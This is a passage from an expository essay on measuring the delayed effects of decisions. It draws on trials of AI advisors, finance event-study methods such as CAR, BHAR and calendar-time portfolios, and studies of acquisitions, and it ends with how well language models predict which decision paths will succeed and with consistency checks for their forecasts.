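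Personalisation had a small but clear benefit at the later date. People whose chatbot had information about them scored 0.05 higher than those whose chatbot did not, although they still did no better than the hobby group.

Two to three weeks is long enough for a passing mood to fade, but short for judging advice about a career. Someone who had started retraining or left a partner would hardly know yet whether that was a good idea. Luettgau and colleagues also studied only a single conversation, but many people ask a chatbot for advice repeatedly. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a newer experiment in which repeated exposure to sycophantic advice affected people's satisfaction with their social lives.

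Good ratings don't guarantee that advice will change what people do, even on the same day. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people made a donation decision after talking to an AI, talking to another person or getting no advice. They judged the AI advisors more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, yet donations did not differ between the groups. An evaluator who relied on ratings would have credited the AI with influence that did not show up in the donations.

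An evaluator can measure the results of business advice in money. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) gave 640 small business owners in Kenya either a standard business guide or a GPT-4 assistant on WhatsApp. The researchers surveyed the owners about their revenue and profits three times beforehand and four times afterwards. The last survey was in late October 2023, about two months after the owners got access.

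On average, the assistant made no detectable difference (an estimated gain of 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.16). But the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports that owners who had been doing poorly before the trial did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained over 15%.

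Otis and colleagues pooled the four later surveys to increase statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real effect. They needed more power because results varied so much between businesses. They report an average monthly profit of about 26,000 Kenyan shillings after the trial began, with a standard deviation of about 31,000. The main result is therefore one average over two months, so it doesn't show whether the effect grew or faded.

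Owners who had been doing poorly were especially likely to follow generic suggestions to lower prices and advertise more. The others found changes that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent that customers wanted. Price cuts and advertising may pay off slowly, so two months may be too short to show whether they were bad decisions, just as 77 hours was too short in Andon Labs' contest between AI-run businesses. Otis and colleagues think the generic advice was simply a poor fit, but in the February 2024 version of their paper they wrote that these owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks.

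None of these studies found a large benefit for users that appeared only later. This is only weak evidence that such benefits are rare, because the studies followed people for between five minutes and about two months, and software projects for little more than six months. Some newer trials plan from the start to measure later results. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week trial of a well-being app. One reason for the trial was that an earlier finding of benefits from chatbot conversations came from a single laboratory measurement. On the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans in advance, a trial of AI support for jobseekers lists separate main outcomes for two rounds of measurement, the first after about four weeks. Another trial on the registry will spend two agricultural seasons following Kenyan farmers who receive AI advice, which is long enough to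 measure harvests.

### When people leave and tools change

Waiting longer to score advice gives people more time to drop out. Suppose an AI advisor leaves 50 users $100 better off and another 50 users $100 worse off, so its average effect is zero. If 30 of the users who are worse off stop answering surveys, the remaining 70 are about $43 better off on average. The advisor then appears to have improved over time, although only the group of people answering has changed.

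Dropout is a minor worry in the two largest advice trials. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their participants and found no evidence that some groups lost more people than others. The missing 5% would have to differ from the rest by 2 points to move a group's average by 0.1. The first-day gap on the same scale was 0.09. In Kenya, 97% of the owners completed all four later surveys. But the researchers had admitted only owners who had already completed three surveys, and people that reliable may use advice differently from others.

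People can also stay in a study and stop using the tool. In their study of Cursor, He and colleagues count a project as an adopter from the month its Cursor settings file first appears, even if nobody uses Cursor a few months later. This helps a manager who wants to know what happens to teams that adopt the tool, but it may understate the effect on teams that keep using it. The researchers still found a gain in speed when they kept only months in which someone had edited the settings file. However, someone was necessarily working on the project in those months, so this comparison probably overstates Cursor's effect.

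The tool may also change. Cursor released its agent features in November 2024 and made them the default in February 2025, so for a project that adopted Cursor in August 2024, the first-month and sixth-month results came from quite different products. Nearly half of the adopters (382 of 806) and some of the comparison projects may also have used other AI coding tools, but He and colleagues found that these tools weakened their estimates only slightly.

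A short trial with a single model avoids this problem, but its results soon apply only to a model that few people still use. The trial that Luettgau and colleagues published in November 2025 used a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the Kenyan assistant ran on GPT-4. The size of the effects measured on these models may be a poor guide to the effects of a model from late 2026. The shape of the payoff curve may carry over better, since a student who copies answers will learn little however good the answers are. The university meta-analysis offers some support for this. It found no significant difference between ChatGPT versions 3.5 and 4, though both are now far behind the best models.

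## Why can a longer window make the measurement worse?

Most trials of AI advice stopped within about two months, too early to catch many slow results. A longer window could catch more of them, but errors in the baseline matter far more over years than over days. In finance, more than a third of the event studies that Kothari and Warner counted followed share prices for a year or more. Many such studies reported that prices kept drifting up or down for years after events such as mergers, stock splits and share issues. Fama (1998), in *Market efficiency, long-term returns, and behavioral finance*, argued that most of these drifts could be due to chance or to errors in the baseline.

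### How a small error becomes a significant result

When the average abnormal return in an event study differs from zero, the event may have had an effect, or the baseline may be wrong. Over a few days the baseline hardly matters. Stocks return about 0.05% on an average day, so a baseline that is wrong by half is off by only about 0.025 percentage points a day. Kothari and Warner compare this error with the effects of 1% or more that short studies typically find. But over a year of 250 trading days, the same error adds up to about 6 percentage points.

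Noise adds up too, but more slowly, and this difference causes what Fama calls the bad-model problem. Suppose that an event has no effect at all, but the baseline predicts a return that is too low by d every month. After N months:

- The false effect in the CAR is N × d, because the error has the same sign every month.
- The standard error, which measures how far noise typically pushes the CAR from its average, is s × √N, where s is the standard error for one month. Good and bad months partly cancel, so it grows only with the square root of N.
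- The t-statistic, which is the estimate divided by its standard error, is therefore about d × √N ÷ s.

Researchers usually call a result significant at the 5% level if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which should happen only 5% of the time when there is no effect. If d is 0.3% and s is 1%, the bad-model problem grows like this:

| Window | False effect | Standard error | t | Chance of a significant result |
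|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.30 | 6% |
| 12 months | 3.6% | 3.5% | 1.04 | 18% |
| 36 months | 10.8% | 6.0% | 1.80 | 44% |
| 60 months | 18.0% | 7.7% | 2.32 | 64% |

The t-statistic passes 1.96 at about 43 months. From then on, the study is more likely than not to report an effect that doesn't exist. Using the average monthly return instead of the total doesn't help, because averaging shrinks the false effect and the standard error by the same factor.

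Studying more companies makes the problem worse. With four times as many independent companies, s falls to 0.5% but d is still 0.3%, so t passes 1.96 after only 11 months. The larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the event's effect plus the baseline's error, but it doesn't remove that error.

Collecting events from many different years doesn't help either. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) gives an example in which the stock market earns 6% a year more than a safe investment. If the baseline overstates by 0.1 how strongly some stocks follow the market, those stocks appear to lose 0.6% a year, or 1.8% over three years, even if nothing happened to them. The market's good and bad years average out to 6%, not zero, so the error remains however many years the sample covers. The three-year error is also large compared with some published findings.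 The paper cites one estimate of −4% for the three-year effect of mergers.

The error depends on how far the market moves as well as on the length of the window. If the baseline misstates how strongly a stock follows the market by 0.3, a 6% market move in one day makes the study's estimate wrong by 1.8 percentage points. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu re-examined a study of companies with political connections to a new Treasury Secretary, whose appointment became news during the 2008 financial crisis. Daily returns exceeded 6% on several of the event days. The original study had found large benefits from the connections, but these disappeared with a better-matched baseline. A short window is therefore safe only when the market is fairly calm or the events fall on unrelated dates.

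### A result that depended on the comparison

Every baseline model leaves out something that affects returns. Even a perfect model would miss chance patterns, such as a decade in which small companies happen to do badly.

Research on share issues shows how much the choice of comparison companies can affect a five-year measurement. In 1995, Loughran and Ritter reported that a dollar invested in each company that issued new shares, and held for five years, produced only about 70% as much wealth as the same investment in companies of similar size. Fama recounts that Brav and Gompers later studied companies selling shares to the public for the first time, and compared them with companies similar in both size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. The figure rose from about 70% to slightly over 100%. The returns were poor, but similar companies that had issued no shares did just as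 badly.

Fama concludes that if investors had overpriced these stocks, the mistake wasn't limited to companies issuing shares. The poor returns of such companies still need explaining, but the estimated effect of issuing shares changes from a large loss to roughly zero.

### Three ways to add up returns

The result also depends on how researchers combine the monthly returns. A CAR adds up the monthly abnormal returns, while a buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) compounds the stock's and the baseline's returns separately and then subtracts the baseline's total from the stock's.

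Fama gives an example in which compounding is misleading. A group of companies gains 10% in the year after an event, while the baseline gains nothing. Over the next four years, both double in value. The event has no further effect, but the buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) grows from 10% to 20%, because 1.1 × 2 − 1.0 × 2 = 0.2. Someone who compared the BHAR after one year and after five might think investors were still reacting to the event.

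Barber and Lyon (1997), in *Detecting long-run abnormal stock returns*, give an example in which adding monthly abnormal returns is misleading. A stock returns 0% in one month and 44% in the next, while the baseline returns 20% in both. The abnormal returns are −20% and 24%, so the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) is 4%. But $100 in either investment grows to $144, so the buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) is zero and the investor has gained nothing by choosing the stock.

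Barber and Lyon prefer buy-and-hold abnormal returns (BHARs) because they measure what an investor who bought and held the stock would have experienced. A 12-month cumulative abnormal return (CAR) tests whether the average monthly abnormal return is zero, not whether investors did better over the year. In a random sample of 10,000 cases, groups of stocks with an average annual BHAR near zero had an average CAR of about 5%.

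Fama agrees that investors' experience is interesting but objects to using buy-and-hold abnormal returns (BHARs) for formal tests. Compounding magnifies the baseline's errors along with the returns, and researchers had tested their baseline models on monthly returns, not five-year ones. The argument from investors' experience and Fama's objection are both sound because they concern different uses. An investor cares how much money is in the account at the end, so the BHAR is a suitable measure of the gain or loss. An evaluator who wants to know when a decision had an effect, or whether it had one, is usually better off with monthly figures.

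The third method, the calendar-time portfolio, also uses monthly figures. For a five-year window, researchers form a portfolio each calendar month of all the companies that had the event in the previous five years, and calculate its abnormal return for that month. The test uses the average of these monthly returns and how much they vary. If technology stocks crash in one month and the portfolio holds 50 of them, the crash counts as one bad month instead of 50 separate pieces of evidence.

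### Too many false alarms

Researchers can check a method by applying it to events that never happened. They pick companies and dates at random and calculate abnormal returns as usual. Since the dates mean nothing, a test at the 5% level should report an effect in about 5% of the samples. *Measuring long-horizon security price performance* (Kothari and Warner, 1997) reports such simulations for windows of up to three years, in which some tests found an effect more than 30% of the time. The problem persisted with many baseline models.

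Skewed returns are part of the problem. A stock can't lose more than 100%, but it can gain several hundred percent, so a few huge winners pull the average far above the typical result. In 200,000 randomly chosen cases, Barber and Lyon found an average one-year buy-and-hold abnormal return (BHAR) of −0.5% but a median of −7.2%, and only 42% of the stocks beat the market index.

Skewness distorts the t-statistic because the huge winners raise both the average and the standard error. A sample that includes one has a high average, but its high standard error keeps t low. A sample without one has a low average and a standard error that is too small, so it can look like strong evidence of a loss. To isolate this effect, Barber and Lyon drew 1,000 samples of 50 numbers from a skewed distribution with a known average of 1. The sample average was significantly below 1 in 6.6% of the samples and significantly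 above 1 in none.

Overlapping windows cause a separate problem. If one company merges in 2019 and another in 2021, their five-year windows share three years, and a recession or a boom in those years affects both. Standard tests treat the two results as independent. Kothari and Warner give a formula for the damage. With n companies and an average correlation of ρ between their abnormal returns, the test understates the standard error by a factor of

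√(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 100 companies, a correlation of only 0.02 inflates the t-statistic by a factor of 1.73. A t-statistic of 1.96 should then be 1.13, and a test meant to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them about 26% of the time. The correlation also tends to rise as windows get longer. *Event study methods in corporate governance studies* (Ekkayokkaya, Paudyal and Sreesing, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which one company has the same event twice within the window. An event study then counts some of that company's returns twice, as if the duplicates were new evidence.

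Calendar-time portfolios avoid the double counting but still need a good baseline. Ang and Zhang (2015), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Event Study Methodology*, tested them on 250 samples of 1,000 random companies with random event dates. One baseline used three factors: the market's return, company size and the ratio of accounting value to market value. The other added momentum, which is the tendency of recent winners to keep winning. The test should have reported an effect 5% of the time:

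| Window | False alarms with three factors | False alarms with four factors |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2% | 25–28% |
| Three years | 1–2% | 55–76% |
| Five years | 4% | 71–94% |

The ranges come from two ways of fitting the model. Adding a factor made the baseline much worse, which Ang and Zhang attribute to overfitting, where a model fits chance patterns in past data. The longer windows also put more companies into each month's portfolio, which probably reduced the noise and so made a steady error easier to mistake for an effect. Kothari and Warner consider it essential in their handbook chapter to allow for all four factors, so specialists disagree about what a good baseline should include.

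### Could the cautious tests miss real effects?

An effect can disappear after a reasonable change of method because the new method is bad at detecting it. Loughran and Ritter raised this objection in 2000 to Fama's view that such a disappearance is a warning sign. They argued that managers issue shares when investors are overpaying, so share issues cluster in the months with the most mispricing. A calendar-time portfolio that weights every month equally then makes the effect harder to detect.

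Suppose 90 companies issue shares in a boom and later lose 2% a month, while 10 issue shares in a quiet period and lose nothing. The average loss per company is 1.8% a month. If the boom and the quiet period get equal weight, the average loss is 1% a month.

Fama suggests giving more weight to months with more precise estimates, which are usually those with more companies, or choosing whatever weights suit the hypothesis. This answers much of the objection, but only if researchers do it. There is a similar dispute over how to weight companies of different sizes. Fama prefers to weight them by market value because the baseline models work badly for small companies. In one study of companies that issued further shares, the apparent loss was 0.42% a month with equal weights (t = −4.8) but only 0.14% with value weights (t = −1.18). The returns alone can't show whether value weights hide a real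 effect because investors misprice small companies more often than large ones, or equal weights exaggerate the effect because the baseline is wrong about small companies.

Loughran and Ritter also complained that the baseline portfolios contain some of the companies that had the event. If issuing shares leads to poor returns, those returns lower the baseline too, so subtracting the baseline removes part of the effect.

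Ang and Zhang report that when Mitchell and Stafford added or subtracted a 15% return over three years in samples of 2,000 companies, the calendar-time test detected the change 99% of the time. The test isn't always weak, but samples that large are rare, and power falls as the window lengthens. Ang and Zhang's own simulations used random event dates and gave every company the same added return, so they don't show how the test performs when managers choose when the events happen.

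### What later methods improved

Barber and Lyon's remedy was to compare each company with a single similar company instead of an index. An index keeps adding newly listed companies, which tend to do badly. The return on an equally weighted index is also calculated as if someone sold each month's winners and bought its losers, which inflates the return because losers often bounce back the next month. A single comparison company has neither problem. It can also have a huge gain, so the differences between the two companies' returns are roughly symmetrical. With this method, the tests gave about the right number of false alarms in nearly all of Barber and Lyon's simulations.

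Ang and Zhang had the best results when they paired each company with the one whose past returns were most closely correlated with its own, then counted how many companies had beaten their partners.

Correlation between results was harder to correct for. One popular method draws thousands of random samples of companies to estimate the range of results that chance could produce. But companies that merge or issue shares aren't a random selection, and their returns move together more than those of random companies. Jegadeesh and Karceski developed a test that estimates these correlations from the data. According to Kothari and Warner, it works well even when all the companies come from one industry, but it is no better than earlier tests at finding real effects.

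Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu recommend a newer baseline called a synthetic control. It is a mix of other companies' stocks, for example 60% of one and 40% of another, with weights chosen so that the mix tracks the company's returns before the event. Researchers don't have to decide in advance which factors matter, but they do have to assume that the mix would have kept tracking the company without the event, which becomes less plausible over a long window.

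The evidence for synthetic controls is mixed. *Does the market model provide a good counterfactual for event studies*, which uses simulations and merger data, finds that they do not improve on the traditional model. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu ran a demanding test using close merger contests, in which several companies bid for the same target. The losing bidders are a natural baseline for the winner because they were similar and wanted the same target. Over long windows, the traditional models did not reproduce the results of this comparison, and the synthetic controls got only weak support. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu conclude that for long windows, finding a natural comparison group is far better than relying on any model.

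### When the baseline for an AI agent drifts

The same arithmetic applies to any score that subtracts a baseline. Suppose an owner gives an AI agent one shop and uses a similar shop under a human manager as the baseline. The agent's shop is in a growing suburb, so whoever ran it, its profit would exceed the other shop's by $100 in the first month, $200 in the second, and so on. The agent gets $7,800 of undeserved credit in the first year and $30,000 over two years. Doubling the window nearly quadruples the total error because the gap between the shops keeps widening. In Fama's example, the monthly error stays the same, so doubling the window only doubles the total.

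The owner's reason for choosing a shop can also create a mismatch. Companies often merge or split their stock after unusually good or bad performance, and Kothari and Warner warn that the companies' past returns are then a poor guide to their later risk. Likewise, an owner who hands over the worst shop after an unlucky quarter will probably see it recover under any manager.

An industry average isn't a safe baseline either. In Ang and Zhang's simulations, the typical randomly chosen company fell more than 20% behind a portfolio of similar companies over five years because a few big winners raised the portfolio's average. No event had affected the company itself. If shops' profits are skewed in the same way, an agent that runs a shop as well as the typical manager will seem to fall further behind every year.

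An agent that manages money can get credit for taking risks. If its portfolio moves 1.3 times as much as the market, and the market earns 6% a year more than a safe investment, the agent will beat the market by about 1.8 points a year without any skill. That adds up to 9 points over five years. In a falling market, the same agent will look incompetent. The evaluator can estimate from past returns how strongly the portfolio follows the market, but the estimate goes out of date when the agent changes its holdings. Finance studies have the same problem. Fama reports that the apparent loss after share issues shrank from 0.38% to 0.24% a month when Mitchell and Stafford allowed for changes in risk over time.

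A long window also includes the effects of later events. Ekkayokkaya and colleagues point out that one corporate decision often leads to others, so a long-term abnormal return may reflect all of them. A shop's profit in month 20 might depend on a new road, a refit or an upgrade to the model behind the agent. The road is not part of the agent's effect, but the refit is if the agent's early success paid for it.

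Human comparison groups are especially likely to drift now, because the people in them can start using AI themselves. Suppose an agent earns $1,000 a month more than managers who work without AI. After six months, half the managers in the comparison group adopt a similar agent and earn the extra $1,000 too. The measured advantage falls to $500 a month, and the total for the year is $9,000 instead of $12,000. The baseline has improved, but the evaluator may think that the agent is getting worse or that its early decisions have stopped paying off. Loughran and Ritter describe a similar problem with baselines that contain the companies under study.

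Both totals can be correct. The agent is worth $12,000 compared with managers who never use AI, and $9,000 compared with what managers actually do over the year. An owner deciding whether to keep the agent probably wants the second figure, while a researcher comparing AI with unaided people wants the first. The evaluator should choose between them before the trial starts and record who in the comparison group uses AI, and from when.

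### What random assignment removes

If an owner with many shops uses a lottery to decide which ones get an agent, good locations, growing suburbs and struggling managers are equally likely to end up in either group. A recession also affects both groups alike, on average. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show that with random assignment and enough companies, the difference between the two groups' averages gives the right answer without any model of what drives returns.

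The owner has to use the lottery to choose which shops get an agent, as well as when each agent starts. If the owner picks the shops by hand but starts the agents on random dates, good and bad months for the market tend to cancel out. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu find that the choice of baseline then hardly matters over a short window. But any lasting mismatch between the chosen shops and the others still adds up every month.

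Even a fair lottery can leave lasting chance differences between the groups. Suppose that advantages such as location make shops' profits vary with a standard deviation of $1,000 a month. With ten shops in each group, the two averages will typically differ by about $450 a month before any agent starts work, which adds up to about $10,700 over two years. The evaluator can remove most of a constant difference by subtracting each shop's earlier profits, though a difference in growth would remain. The evaluator should calculate the standard error from the variation between the shops' two-year totals. Treating the 24 months as 24 independent results can make a chance difference look like a significant effect, just as a bad baseline can.

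A longer window gives managers in the comparison group more time to adopt AI, and shops more time to affect each other. Random assignment doesn't prevent either. If an agent's shop takes $500 a month of profit from a comparison shop nearby, the measured gap is $1,000 a month, although the owner of both shops has gained nothing. A simulator can keep the groups separate, but it models the business imperfectly.

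An owner with only one shop can't run a lottery. The best substitute may be a comparison group like the losing bidders in a merger contest, such as shops whose owners applied for the same agent too late to get one.

With records from enough other shops, an evaluator can also test the baseline the way finance researchers test theirs. The evaluator pretends that shops without an agent got one on a random date, then scores these imaginary agents over three months, a year and two years. If the share of imaginary agents with a statistically significant effect is near 5% at three months but far higher at two years, the baseline is too poor for a two-year window.

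## Can a judgement made on the day of the decision replace waiting?

Short windows miss late results, and long windows let errors in the baseline build up. Share prices may avoid both problems for publicly traded companies, because investors pay today for the profits they expect later. Suppose a company signs a contract that will add $10 million a year to its profits indefinitely. If investors want a return of 10% a year, the contract is worth $100 million to them on the day they hear about it. If the company was worth $5 billion, its shares should rise by 2% at once. An evaluator who measures that rise can estimate the value of the whole payoff curve within days.

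The usual window runs from the day before an announcement to the day after, which is short enough that the baseline hardly matters. An error of half the average daily return of 0.05% adds up to less than 0.08 percentage points over the three days. Little unrelated news arrives in that time, too. Kothari and Warner call short-window methods "quite reliable".

This assumes that investors forecast the payoff curve well and that nothing else moves the price on those days. Researchers have relied on these assumptions most heavily when studying acquisitions, and a large study has now tested whether the early price reaction matches what happened later.

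### What happened after 47,000 acquisitions

Ben-David, Bhattacharya and Jacobsen (2020), in *The (Missing) Relation Between Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, studied more than 47,000 acquisitions that US companies announced between 1980 and 2018. They calculated the acquirer's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) over three days and over 11 days, then compared it with several later outcomes:

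- Write-downs: A company that pays more for a business than its identifiable assets are worth records the difference as goodwill, and must reduce that figure if the business loses value. Of 6,128 deals that the researchers could trace, 14.8% led to a substantial write-down within five years. The average write-down was 57% of the purchase price.
- Operating performance: This is the acquirer's return on its assets in the first three years after the deal, and again in years four to six, compared with its industry and its own earlier record.
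- Completion: Some acquirers withdrew after announcing a deal.

The correlations between CAR and these outcomes ranged from −0.01 to 0.02. The write-down and performance measures correlated with each other at 0.13 to 0.67, so they seem to reflect something real about how deals turn out. The link between CAR and completion was statistically significant but tiny. When CAR was one percentage point lower, the chance of withdrawal was about 0.05 percentage points higher.

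A higher CAR could even go with a worse outcome. Ben-David and colleagues sorted the deals into 16 types by size, payment method and whether the target had traded shares. The type with the highest average CAR, 2.8%, also had the most write-downs, which followed 25% of its deals compared with 15% of all deals.

The outcomes were partly predictable on the day of the announcement. The researchers built a simple statistical model from facts that were public at the time, such as the size of the deal, the acquirer's debt and whether it was paying in cash or shares. They fitted the model to earlier deals and tested it on later ones. Of the tenth of deals that the model rated most likely to go through, 99.0% did, compared with 81.6% of the tenth it rated least likely. Ranking the same deals by CAR, the market's reaction, gave 95.7% and 93.3%. The model explained only about 4% of the variation in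 operating performance between later deals, and CAR explained none. The public facts therefore predicted outcomes better than the market's reaction did, but they were a weak guide to any single deal.

Over five years, acquirers that the model ranked in the top 30% also earned 8 to 11 percentage points more than those in the bottom 30%. Ranking by CAR produced a gap of less than 3 points. If the price on announcement day had already reflected the deal's long-run value, public facts should not have predicted later abnormal returns. But this comparison uses five-year buy-and-hold returns, which are exposed to the bad-model problem, so some of the gap may come from the baseline.

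The operating results have a different weakness because they cover the whole acquirer. A small purchase barely affects them, so even a perfect first-day judgement of the deal would correlate only weakly with them. Several facts in the model also describe the acquirer, so they may partly predict how it would have done without the deal. CAR did no better at predicting write-downs, which are the strongest evidence because they concern the purchased business itself and because the researchers left out deals worth less than 5% of the acquirer's market value.

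### Why the price moves for other reasons

In 2020, Microsoft bought CyberX for $160 million. Microsoft's cumulative abnormal return (CAR) around the announcement was 2.25%, or $33.5 billion. Taken literally, this means investors thought Microsoft had made about 200 times its money. If the purchase had only doubled its money, the gain would have been about 0.01% of Microsoft's value, which even the small baseline error of a three-day window could hide.

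Ben-David and colleagues argue that the market's reaction to an acquisition combines the value of the deal with news about the acquirer. A company may buy another because its own research project has failed, or because a new chief executive wants to enter a different market. When investors learn of the purchase, they also learn something about these reasons and revalue the whole company. If the acquirer is huge, a small percentage change in its estimated value can be far larger than anything the deal itself could earn or lose.

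Three findings fit this explanation:

- The size of the reaction in dollars depended 6 to 13 times more on the size of the acquirer than on the size of the deal.
- For 128 of 140 acquisitions by the technology company Cisco, the implied gain or loss was larger than the purchase price. The same was true of about 27% of all deals.
- When acquirers cancelled a deal, their shares often failed to reverse the first reaction. After a negative reaction to the announcement, only 53% had a positive one to the cancellation.

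Ordinary noise could produce much of the same pattern, though. A random 1% movement in market value is $10 billion for a company worth $1 trillion and $10 million for a company worth $1 billion, whatever either is buying. It matters to an evaluator whether the pattern comes from noise or from news that regularly accompanies a certain kind of deal, because only the noise averages out over many deals.

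Payment in shares is a clearer example of such news. Managers are more willing to pay with their company's shares when they think the shares are overpriced, so investors treat the offer as a warning and the price falls. EventStudyTools' *Event Studies in M&A Research* cites a comparison by Savor and Lu of acquirers that offered shares. Those that completed their deals did about 31% better over three years than those whose deals failed for outside reasons, such as a regulator's objection. The deals seem to have helped shareholders even though the announcements looked like bad news. (This is again a long-window result, but a calendar-time portfolio gave a similar figure of 25%.)

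Shifting the measurement window by a day or two can also affect the result. EventStudyTools reports that Microsoft's shares fell by about 2% on the day it announced its $68 billion purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard. Ben-David and colleagues put the cumulative abnormal return (CAR) at +2.42%, a gain of about $55 billion. Both figures can be right, because the first is the raw change on a single day and the second compares three days with a baseline, but they point to opposite conclusions about the deal.

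### Does this rule out short windows?

In *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David summarizes the version that the *Journal of Finance* published in 2026 with Ruidi Huang as a fourth author. Ben-David notes that expert witnesses use announcement returns in lawsuits over mergers, and urges courts and company boards to be cautious with them.

EventStudyTools, which offers software for event studies, accepts the result but defends the method. It says CAR measures how investors changed their expectations on the day, not what the deal would eventually deliver. That is a fair defence of CAR as a record of opinion, but it doesn't help an evaluator who wants to use investors' reaction in place of later results.

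*The Effects of Information Acquisition in M&As* (Wang, 2021) partly supports using share prices to judge a deal when it is announced. Wang studied 967 deals between public US companies and counted how often investors downloaded the companies' official filings around each announcement. The combined return of buyer and target matched later operating performance more closely when investors had downloaded more filings. The improvement was significant only for deals that drew enough downloads from professional investors. Ben-David and colleagues also tested combined returns and found no significant link with write-downs or operating performance, but they pooled deals that investors had studied closely with deals that few had looked at. Both results can hold if prices are informative only after enough investors have studied the deal.

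Another possible defence is that investors often expect a deal before the company announces it. If they already think a deal is 80% likely, its announcement moves the price by only a fifth of what they think the deal is worth. Doubt about whether the deal will be completed also shrinks the reaction. To test these explanations, Ben-David and colleagues removed deals that had been rumoured in the press or came from frequent buyers, and looked separately at deals that were very likely to go through, but CAR still failed to predict the outcomes.

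The study covers only acquisitions, so it doesn't show that short windows are unreliable in general. *Event Studies*, a chapter of an online guide to data analysis, lists what an evaluator needs before treating a short-window return as the effect of an event: a precise date that nobody anticipated, no other news in the window and a correct baseline. An unexpected court ruling that costs a company a tenth of its value can meet these conditions well. The company didn't choose the date, so investors learn little about its private plans from the ruling, and the effect is much larger than the noise in a three-day return. Managers, by contrast, make acquisitions for reasons investors can't see, and an acquisition is often small compared with the buyer. Even when the two companies were about the same size, information about the deal accounted for only about half of the reaction.

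Most business decisions resemble acquisitions in this respect. If a listed company announced that an AI agent would now run its purchasing, investors would learn about the company's costs, staff and management plans as well as about the agent. They would never hear about most of the agent's individual orders.

### Judging an agent's choice before the results arrive

Without a share price, an evaluator needs a person or an AI model to read the decision on the day it is made and predict, as investors would, how it will turn out. The overseer in MONA makes this kind of forecast to train an agent. Here the forecast would replace a later measurement, so its accuracy needs to be tested separately.

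Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, tested how well AI models make such predictions. They searched records of AI agents working on software and machine-learning research for decision forks, points where an agent could go in two directions and one led to a better result. Some forks came from two attempts at the same task that went in different directions, after which one passed and the other failed. Others came from a single attempt in which the agent chose a direction, ran into a failure, went back and succeeded another way.

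For each fork, Pan and colleagues gave a model the task, the work up to that point and a neutral description of the two directions, but no information about what happened afterwards. They asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing scores 25%.

The best of 14 models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.7% on the resulting benchmark of 502 questions. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. The more useful finding for choosing a window is that scores were lower when the decisive evidence appeared later. The 14 models averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible at the fork, but only 21.0%, no better than guessing, when the evidence appeared only after a completed check or more substantial work.

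More reasoning made little difference to the scores. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting lowered its score by 0.2 percentage points, while a smaller model gained 2.2 points. Both models wrote the longest reasoning on the forks whose evidence arrived latest, and those were the forks where they did worst.

Models with good judgement can still score low on these forks, because if both directions were equally good bets and one happened to fail, nobody could have picked the winner in advance. Two human reviewers judged 100 of the questions after seeing summaries of the outcomes, and 98.8% of their clear preferences agreed with the benchmark's answers. This shows that the answers fit what happened later, but not that anyone could have known them at the time. Whatever the reason for the low scores, an evaluator can't rely on a model's early verdict for these decisions,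 which are also the ones that require the longest wait.

Training did improve the judgements. Pan and colleagues took Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, showed one copy the right answers and trained another copy on the reasoning it wrote. On software tasks that the second copy had not trained on, its score rose from 30.0% to 47.9%. They then gave its advice to an agent attempting 41 such tasks:

| Advice to the agent | Tasks completed |
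|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| From the trained model | 33.7% |
| Always correct | 39.0% |

The advice covered choices that had come up in earlier attempts at the same tasks, so some of the gain may come from knowing which choices would arise. An agent facing a new supplier or a new market would not have that help. The benchmark also covers only technical work in which the results arrived before the end of the attempt, so it offers no direct evidence about whether a model can foresee customers leaving six months after a price rise.

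### Testing forecasts that nobody can check yet

An evaluator who asks a model for the probability that a contract will be profitable in 2028 must wait until then to check the forecast against the outcome. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, propose testing immediately whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another.

Suppose a model assigns a 20% chance to a supplier going bankrupt by 2028, and a 50% chance to the contract losing money if that happens. It should then assign a 10% chance to both happening. If it assigns 25% when prompted for this directly, at least one of the three forecasts must be wrong, and the evaluator knows this years before 2028.

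Paleka and colleagues measure the size of an inconsistency by the profit that a trader could make from it with certainty. If a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance in an election that one of them must win, a trader could sell it a $1 bet on each for $1.20 in total and pay out only $1. Their actual measure uses a market in which prices move as the trader bets, so the guaranteed profit is smaller. When a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the profit is

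−2 × ln(√(p × (1 − q)) + √((1 − p) × q))

This is zero when p and q add up to 1. It is about 0.04 when both are 60%, and about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%. Paleka and colleagues count values of 0.01 or more as failures.

They applied ten such checks to forecasters built on eight language models, using questions that had already resolved by August 2024. They then compared each forecaster's consistency with its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and what happened. A lower Brier score is better, and a forecaster that always answers 50% gets 0.25. In the table, a correlation near 1 means that the more consistent forecasters were also the more accurate ones. The last row compares accuracy with the models' error rates on college exam questions:

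| Compared with forecast accuracy | Questions from prediction sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities, as in the supplier example | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on exam questions | 0.55 | 0.38 |

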